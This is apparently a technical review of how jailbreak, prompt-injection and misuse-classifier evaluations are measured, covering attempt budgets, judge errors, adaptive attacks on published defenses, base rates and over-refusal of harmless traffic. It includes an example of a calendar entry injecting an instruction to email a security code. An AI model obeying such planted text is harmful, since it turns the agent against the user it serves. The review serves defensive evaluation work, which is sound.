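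The budget should also reflect how many attempts an attacker can make in practice. He and colleagues count calls to the target model because AI companies limit how many requests a customer can send and may suspend accounts that repeatedly send harmful ones. These restrictions make a budget of 10,000 attempts less realistic for a closely monitored service, but they do not apply to a model that attackers have downloaded and run on their own computers.

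Counting calls leaves out other costs, such as the attacker's own computing and the human effort of writing an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, instead ranks four leading models by how much money it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This is closer to what a company wants to know when deciding on safeguards, but the cost depends on how good the testers' attacks are.

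### Budgets in current tests

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported results at two query budgets. The researchers created 100 scenarios in which an AI agent uses software tools for a user while an attacker tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool. The attacker was also an AI system and could query the target up to 320 times per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

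| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

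Gemini 4 Argon is clearly the most robust model in every column, but the size of its lead depends on how the tester measures it. Between 150 and 320 queries, its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash grows only from 53 to 56 percentage points, while Gemini 3.8 Flash goes from failing five times as often as Gemini 4 Argon to failing 2.6 times as often. Gemini 4 Argon gets a perfect score against the weaker attacker, which is a ceiling effect. The strongest attack produces a floor effect, with the last four models tied at 1%, or one scenario each.

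The results also differ from what the formula for independent attempts predicts. If all the scenarios were equally hard, 87% resistance after 150 queries would imply 74% after 320. If some were harder than others, the expected resistance would be even higher, because the attacker would succeed on the easy ones first. Resistance was actually 66%, as the attacker succeeded on 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and 21 more in the next 170. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be luck, but the attacker also used information from earlier queries, which would make later ones more effective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns more generally that near-identical repeats, varied attempts and adaptive attacks produce different curves, so one kind of test cannot replace another.

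Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without the additional defenses Google puts around them. They gave the attacker harmless goals, such as logging a blood pressure reading nobody had asked for, to measure whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source separately from whether it recognizes danger. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often an attacker could cause serious harm through a Google product.

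Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and report the chance that an attack breaks a model in one attempt. In November 2026, that chance on the chemical test was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The difference is clear for a single attempt, but after 100 independent attempts, the limits given earlier would put the chance of a break anywhere from 1.4% to 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and from 5.7% to more than 99% for Gemini 4 Neon. Because these ranges overlap, we cannot tell from the one-attempt scores alone which model would better withstand a persistent attacker.

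Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models, and success varies widely among participants. They broke a model in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, counting each message as an attempt. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever succeeded. The 2.8% rate is therefore an average over many people who never broke a model and a smaller group who did, some of them many times.

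Some companies report success rates for several attempt limits. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 did so for prompt injection, as VentureBeat reported. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. The environment mattered even more than the number of attempts, since all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment.

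In mid-2026, it was not yet standard to report jailbreak success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four companies and found that only Anthropic showed how success rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta showed results for several attempt limits.

Even when readers know how many attempts were allowed, they can misread a success rate if they do not know what it counts. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards in a web browser, against an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. This is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded. If each environment received 100 attacks, the same 1.4% could mean that every attack worked in 1.4% of the environments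 and none worked elsewhere, or that one or two worked in each environment.

### Requests that are not harmful

Choosing the number of attempts well does not help if models have no reason to refuse the requests. The 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' study were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but models answered 80% to 94% of the requests in some categories without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one in the adult content category that asked for tips on using dating apps.

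They checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have violated the policy, and answering two others clearly would not have. The remaining seven were borderline, often because they asked whether a model could do something forbidden instead of asking it to do so. The original study presented it as surprising, given OpenAI's ban, that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the wording of the requests is a simpler explanation for that result.

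Harmless requests that every model answers make the models look more alike, as do other items that every model fails. Each answer counts as a successful attack, so a model that fails half as often on the harmful requests may look only slightly safer.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. A higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may mean only that the adult content requests were easier to answer safely or more ambiguous. The Chapmans' warning about comparing deficits on unmatched tasks applies here. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use, because it would then show how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

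### Judges that err more on some models

Most studies use software to judge the answers, because a large budget produces far too many for people to read. If a judge correctly flags a share T of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones, a single-attempt test will on average report

reported ASR = T × true ASR + F × (1 − true ASR)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both comply half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The reported jailbreak success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second model's. The judge's equal overall accuracy hides the fact that it misses more harm from the first model and raises more false alarms about the second.

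Real judges make such uneven errors. In an earlier jailbreak study, Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that their judges often misjudged a distinctive kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% and 36%.

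*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, and 81% to 94% of their flags were correct. If half the answers in a test were harmful, the measured success rate would be about 58% using the classifier and 3% or 4% using the chat model that caught the fewest.

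*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did even worse, on average only slightly better than chance. It used 6,642 human labels on answers to several kinds of attack, and accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject. However, people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result measures accuracy on difficult cases rather than over a whole test. These cases still matter because nearly every reported success is an answer that some judge has flagged.

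A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate more when more attempts are allowed. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. With 100 attempts per request, the measured success rate will be about 63% even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks relying on many samples benefited disproportionately from such errors.

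Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success rate depended on both the number of attempts and the method of judging responses. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% using a check for refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier, and 50% using a language model with a detailed scoring guide. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent. After an informal reading, the researchers estimated the true rate at about 42%. Repeated requests therefore exposed a real weakness, but the refusal-phrase check gave a success rate more than twice that estimate.

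One recommendation is to plot success against the number of attempts and to allow plain requests as many attempts as the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend measuring the errors of the judge that scores responses separately for each model and attack method. In their example, two models comply equally often, but their reported rates differ by 14 points. Correcting both rates with the judge's average error rates would widen the gap to about 23 points.

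## Prompt-injection and jailbreak defenses under fixed and adaptive attacks

Prompt injections differ from jailbreaks in that the user is the victim, not the attacker. For example, a user asks an agent how many appointments they have on May 15, but an attacker has written in a calendar entry that the agent must first email a security code to a stranger. Researchers and companies have published many defenses against both kinds of attack. Some filter out suspicious text, some use extra instructions or training to make the model ignore planted commands, and others only restrict what the agent can do.

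Researchers measure how much a defense helps by comparing how often an attack succeeds with and without it, so the result depends on the attack. Suppose a defense cuts the odds of a successful attack to a tenth. Against a weak attack that succeeds 1% of the time, there is little to prevent, so the defense lowers the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Against one that succeeds 76% of the time, it lowers the rate by 52 points, to 24%. Against one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, it again lowers the rate by only 0.9 points, so it looks useless even though it cuts the odds just as much.

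### Robustness curves for image classifiers

Image recognition researchers dealt with this problem first. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by slightly changing its pixels, and researchers set the strength of the attack by limiting how much any pixel can change. A common limit is 8/255, or about 0.03, when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 classifiers over a range of perturbation limits and plotted accuracy against attack strength. TRADES and PGD-AT were two of the best defenses, and TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a limit of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. They concluded that a comparison at one setting cannot establish that one defense is more robust than another.

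This reversal may not matter much in practice. The developers of both defenses trained them to withstand changes of up to 8/255, and 0.15 is almost five times as large. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that at 0.2, most of the pictures in this dataset are unrecognizable even to people. Someone worried about changes too small to notice could reasonably prefer TRADES. A curve lets readers find the result for the size of change that concerns them.

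Carlini and colleagues also use the curve to check the attack. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy is still high there, the attack is faulty. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still recommends the curve as the main tool for evaluating image classifiers.

The other lasting rule from this period is that evaluators must test a defense against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to it. Static attacks are fixed in advance, so at best they have been tuned to older defenses. Some image defenses stopped static attacks only by hiding the signal those attacks followed, without fixing the underlying weakness. Carlini and colleagues consider a test against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

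Text attacks have no equivalent of the pixel limit on image attacks. An attack on a language model gets stronger with the attacker's skill, knowledge of the defense and number of attempts, and these have no common scale. Most researchers therefore report one result for a static attack and one for an adaptive attack, instead of a curve across attack strengths.

### Twelve defenses tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

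Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools such as email and banking, static attacks succeeded against these defenses as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% under static attacks to 96% under adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks were somewhat less successful against PIGuard, a filter, at 71%. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defense worked and 95% when the attacker did.

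It is hard to tell from these results which defense is best. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign all look good under static attacks and bad under adaptive ones, with little difference between them in either test. PIGuard's 71% looks better, but Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable. They followed each defense's original test procedure and used whichever attack they thought most likely to beat it. Those choices suit their aim of finding out whether each defense could be broken.

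Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker a large amount of computing power, because they were not studying how hard each defense is to break. A defense that makes attacks take 100 times as much computing power can therefore get the same score as one that does nothing. They argue that a defense is not secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. That is a fair standard for an agent with access to a bank account. For low-value targets, increasing the computing power an attack needs may be enough, and the researchers accept that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks.

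Even these attacks were not the strongest possible. On a selected set of scenarios, one of the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

### Ten defenses against the same attacker

Ranking defenses requires testing them in the same way. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompt-injection defenses using the same tasks, static attack and adaptive attacker. The table shows the attack success rates for four of them with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, as the agent. DRIFT restricts the agent's actions, and the other three filter what it reads.

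| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Of the four defenses, PIGuard ranks first against the static attack and third against the adaptive one. The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time against an agent with no defense and less often with any of the four in place.

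The new order does not hold for every model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded 4.6% of the time against PIGuard and 9.0% against DRIFT, so PIGuard stayed ahead. The order of the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI also differs between tests. ProtectAI did better in this test, but in the October 2025 test attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI and 71% against PIGuard. The two tests used different models and gave the attacker different information, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Adaptive attacks vary in strength as much as static ones do.

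*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks on a small open model succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defenses that had looked strongest under static attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

A defense can also seem effective because the model it is tested on already resists the attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so every defense tested on that model seemed almost perfect.

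The results also depend on how much the user's request leaves open. When a request named the action and all its details, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. When the request left the choice of action to outside material, as in "do everything on my to-do list", the rate was 54.2%. A benchmark with more requests of the second kind would make PIGuard look much worse. Ma and colleagues note that people typically leave some details to their agents.

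Defenses with low attack success rates can also block useful work, and a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect security score. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

### The Progent test

In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues reported in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that an adaptive attack on Progent did no better than the static one. Progent checks every action an agent tries to take against a set of rules. The check runs outside the model, so an attacker who fools the model still has to get a forbidden action past the rules. But a language model writes and updates those rules, and the adaptive attack targeted that part of the system.

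The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and ran the whole test three times.

| Application | No defense, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
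| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

No defense could have shown a benefit in the workspace application, because the attack never succeeded there. Narisetty and colleagues checked that this was not due to a fault in the test. In the case they traced, the agent read the planted instruction but did not follow it. The agent could also carry out three of the six harmful goals when asked directly. They think the attack failed on the small model because the workspace tasks mostly involved reading and summarizing, while the banking and Slack tasks already involved taking actions.

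Progent lowered the average attack success rate by 21.6 points across all three applications, but the reduction would be about 32 points without workspace. The ratio between the average success rates without and with Progent is about six to one either way, because the zeros from workspace shrink both averages by the same proportion. A benchmark with many tasks on which attacks never work will therefore make every defense's benefit look smaller in percentage points.

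Progent improved security but also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under the static attack, from 45.2% with no defense to 27.1%.

### A strong defense or a weak attacker

The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the static one, 2.6% against 4.2%, which suggests that it may have been weak. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the static attack, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues include this comparison among their basic checks. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions, and they say their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

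The evaluation covered only the three conditions in the table, which did not include the adaptive attack on the agent without Progent. The 4.2% on Slack would be good evidence for Progent if the attack had succeeded on half of the undefended cases, but almost no evidence if it had succeeded on 5%. The three runs repeated the same few tasks, so they show that the result is reproducible on those tasks, not that it would be the same on others.

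As in Kaur's red-teaming example, a failed attack is stronger evidence that a defense is strong if the same attacker usually beats weak ones. If an attacker beats 90% of weak defenses and no strong ones, a failed attack raises the probability that the defense is strong from, say, 50% to 91%. If the attacker beats only 20% of weak defenses, that probability rises to just 56%.

Ma and colleagues provide better evidence for Progent because their adaptive attacker was clearly capable of breaking other defenses on the same agent. It succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard and 52.4% with no defense. The best of four earlier adaptive attacks had succeeded only 5.1% of the time against Progent, so a better attacker could still raise the success rate further.

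*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used one adaptive attacker to test nine defense setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only setup that worked was a filter, written in ordinary code, that checked the model's answers before the user saw them. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be one in 5,000. But they all came from one attacker, so the bound does not cover attackers who use other methods.

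In other cases, the attack's failure is uninformative. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a training method that makes agents more resistant to injection, tried an existing adaptive attack that learns from its successes. The attack never succeeded against most combinations of model and defense, so it had no information about which attempts came closer. This is a floor effect on the attacker's side. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that its method works against static attacks.

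One working attack proves that a defense can be broken, but no number of failed attacks proves that it is secure. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on a system known to be weak. A defense's developers have a particular reason to do this because they benefit when the attack fails.

### Measuring the loss from a baseline

The MLCommons consortium, which develops shared AI benchmarks, has tried to put models' resistance to jailbreaks on a common scale. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October, sent each of eight open models the same harmful requests twice, once plainly and once rewritten as a jailbreak. They report

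Resilience Gap = safe answers to plain requests (%) − safe answers under attack (%)

The results cover 11 attacks and 264 requests, with 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average increase of 7.57 points. The 18.65% is an average over individual answers, so the larger number of attempts under attack does not in itself raise it.

If a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of plain requests, a jailbreak success rate of 20% does not show that the jailbreak had any effect. Subtracting the baseline rate corrects for this, but it brings back the problem with comparing gaps that Loftus described. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows how many times higher the odds of an unsafe answer were under attack.

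| Kind of harm | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 12.6 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.6 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 1.3 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.8 |

The attacks weakened safeguards more for non-violent crimes than for child sexual exploitation when measured in percentage points, but less when measured in odds. The baselines also come from small samples. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers from 24 requests to each of eight models. Maple and colleagues note that categories with high baselines have less room to get worse. The same applies to models. A model that complied with every plain request could not become less safe under attack, so its gap could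 not be above zero.

The size of the gap also reflects how the researchers chose the test requests. They kept requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, then favored those that most of the models had answered safely. This left many safe answers that an attack could turn unsafe. For each attack, they also chose the settings that worked best on three models. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was later among the eight models tested, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated its gap.

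Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they scored as safer under attack. They may have recognized the jailbreaks and refused them, or failed to understand the rewritten requests. The judge may also have scored unusual answers incorrectly. All the attacks were static and came from published work or community submissions, so a model that has learned to spot familiar jailbreaks could do well against them and still fail against an adaptive attacker.

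The average also mixes strong and weak attacks. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while several other kinds did so only 12% to 15% of the time. A real attacker would concentrate on the attacks that work. Adding more weak attacks to the benchmark would shrink every model's gap without making any model safer.

Errors by the automated judge add uncertainty. On answers that people had labeled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe model would then appear unsafe 37.9% of the time, twice the overall rate under attack. The labeled answers must have been unusually hard to judge, so the judge's error rate on the full test is unknown. Judge error alone could produce the whole average gap if the judge wrongly flagged safe answers to jailbreaks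 about eight percentage points more often than safe answers to plain requests.

The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues caution that the drop to 7.57 is not direct evidence that models have become safer, since the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

### OpenAI's change of jailbreak test

OpenAI had the opposite problem with its own jailbreak test, on which its reasoning models almost never failed. The test inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. In August 2025, o3 gave safe answers to 98.5% of the prompts about non-violent crime and gpt-5-thinking to 99.5%. OpenAI called the two models generally on par, although o3 failed three times as often on those prompts and more often in each of the other three categories. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting the difference on non-violent crime would take about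 1,550 prompts per model.

With GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI replaced this test with a harder one based on red-teaming exercises. The attacker holds a conversation with the model and can probe, adapt and escalate. The new test separates the models clearly. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2.

The new test is closer to what Carlini and colleagues recommend. Its score, which OpenAI calls the worst-case defender success rate, better reflects how well a model resists a persistent attacker than an average over many weak attacks does. However, OpenAI changed the attacks, the conversation length and the scoring at the same time, so a lower score on the new test than on the old one would not mean that a model had become less safe. Running both tests on the same few models would show how the two scales relate. The origin of the attacks may also explain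 part of the large gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the red-teamers developed them against GPT-5.1 or older models, the test would favor newer models.

OpenAI did not make the same change for prompt injection. The GPT-5.4 card still reports two tests of known attacks, both drawn from OpenAI's training data. OpenAI acknowledges that these tests do not measure how well a model generalizes to new attacks.

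## Misuse classifiers tested on balanced and realistic mixes of requests

AI companies also screen requests with classifiers, which are often smaller models that run alongside the main one. A classifier scores each request and flags those that pass a threshold, which the company then blocks or sends for review. Nearly all requests in actual use are harmless, but researchers often test classifiers on sets in which about half the requests are attacks. The mix can determine which classifier looks better.

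The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of attacks that a classifier flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are attacks, and it depends on the base rate π, the share of attacks among all requests:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose classifier A catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, while classifier B catches 80% and flags 0.01%. The table compares them on a test set split evenly between attacks and harmless requests, and on traffic with one attack per 10,000 requests. The F1 score, common in this field, is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate (TPR).

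| Measure | A, half attacks | B, half attacks | A, one attack in 10,000 | B, one attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| FPR | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 90% | 99.0% | 99.988% |
| Precision | 99.0% | 99.99% | 0.9% | 44% |
| F1 score | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Classifier A scores higher than classifier B on accuracy and F1 in the balanced test, but lower on both in realistic traffic. In a million real requests, 100 of which are attacks, A catches 95 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, while B catches 80 and raises about 100.

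TPR and FPR don't change with the mix because TPR is computed only from attacks and FPR only from harmless requests. Accuracy, precision and F1 do change because they combine the two groups. Accuracy is nearly useless when attacks are this rare, since a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 99.990% of the time, more often than A or B. By accuracy, A is better only if attacks make up more than about 6% of requests.

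Which classifier a company should prefer depends on what it wants to prevent. In the realistic mix, A stops 15 more attacks than B but raises about 9,900 more false alarms, or 660 for each extra attack stopped. That could be worthwhile to block help with a nerve agent, but probably not to block spam. In the balanced test, A catches about 15 extra attacks for each extra false alarm, so the added false alarms look negligible. A and B could even be the same classifier with two different thresholds, and a developer who chose the more accurate threshold on the balanced set would pick A's.

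Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless request. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that produce far too many false alarms for practical use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 whose precision was only 24% when 2% of cases were attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) instead compares detectors at very low false positive rates. At its default threshold, a popular detector called PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless inputs, a false positive rate the paper considers too high for any model provider to accept.

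### Base rates in computer security

Security researchers met this problem long before language models. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that records a million log entries a day. If there were two intrusions a day and each left traces in ten entries, 2 in every 100,000 entries would come from an intrusion. A detector that flagged all of these entries and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would be right in about 66% of its alarms. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be right in only about 2%.

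The detection rate affects precision much less. If the detector with the lower false positive rate caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system, because a security officer who keeps finding nothing will start to ignore it. No experiments had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

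When a classifier blocks requests automatically, there is no human reviewer for false alarms to tire. The burden on harmless users depends only on the false positive rate, regardless of how many attackers there are. Precision does matter if a flag leads to human review or a suspended account.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless apps can change which classifier scores higher. The researchers tested two published classifiers of Android malware, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using a collection of 129,728 apps. About 10% of the apps were malicious, in line with estimates for Android that ranged from 6% to 18.8%. They trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. To raise the share of malware in the test, they removed harmless apps. The table gives F1 scores for versions whose training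 data was 90% malware.

| Classifier | Test with 90% malware | Test with 10% malware |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.96 | 0.30 |

The malicious apps were the same in both tests, so each classifier's true positive rate stayed constant and only its precision changed. The four scores imply that MaMaDroid caught about 97% of the malware but flagged about half of the harmless apps, while DREBIN caught about 91% and flagged about a quarter. When the test contained few harmless apps, MaMaDroid's false alarms barely lowered its score.

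However, published scores were too high mainly because the classifiers did not have to recognize future malware, and less because of the mix. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested MaMaDroid on 90% malware, without separating old apps from new ones, it scored 0.97. With 10% malware in both sets, it scored 0.83, and when all the test apps were also newer than the training apps, it scored 0.32.

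### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested its misuse classifiers separately on attacks and on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes their training. A language model generated harmful and harmless examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier learned from these examples to screen users' requests, and another learned to screen the main model's answers as it wrote them.

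The company invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for one. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody submitted a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

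The prototype was a great success on this evidence alone, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A test on traffic alone would therefore have ruled it out. Such a test has the opposite weakness, because a classifier that never flags anything gets the best possible result.

An improved version covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also did better than the prototype on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, although those prompts were written against the prototype. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons only. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The system blocked 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts with this version and 14% without it. The drop from 44% to 0.38% therefore reflects a narrower task as well as a better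 classifier.

The researchers set the thresholds of the chemical-weapons version to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms under fixed limits on several sets of harmless prompts, rather than using a balanced score. Even so, if one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 2% of the requests blocked by a classifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.38% would be attacks.

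The average over all traffic also hides large differences between types of requests. The same classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the collection of chats described earlier. They flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The GPQA rate is almost 70 times the increase in refusals on ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the classifiers could not interpret the harder questions well enough.

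*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. One is a rebuilt version of the earlier design, and another, the "exchange" classifier, reads each answer together with the request. The two-stage system uses a classifier that needs little compute to decide which conversations a better one should check. The final system replaces that first classifier with a simple probe of the main model's internal activity. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability here if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

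| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system ranks first on attacks and third on traffic. An evaluator with only the traffic results would have chosen the two-stage system, which refused 360 requests per million, compared with 500 for the final system. Anthropic also had to consider computing power, and the final system needed about an eighth as much as the two-stage one.

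The final system's advantage against attacks is uncertain because red-teamers found so few serious vulnerabilities. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, they would have had about a 48% chance of finding no more than one in 198,000 queries. The traffic results are more precise because production traffic supplies far more data.

In Cunningham and colleagues' study, the final system refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by a rebuilt version of the earlier design. They emphasize a larger drop, from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 study, but the two studies used different classifiers, main models and samples of traffic, and the 2025 figure covers chemical weapons only.

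### Harmless prompts with attack-like words

A guard model is a classifier that checks the text going into or out of another model. Many guard models react to particular words, so how often they raise false alarms depends heavily on which harmless prompts the test includes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026) found that adding one word typical of attacks to a harmless prompt raised refusals by 40–50%, while comparable ordinary words had no such effect. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes the same reliance on keywords and tests it with harmless prompts built around such keywords.

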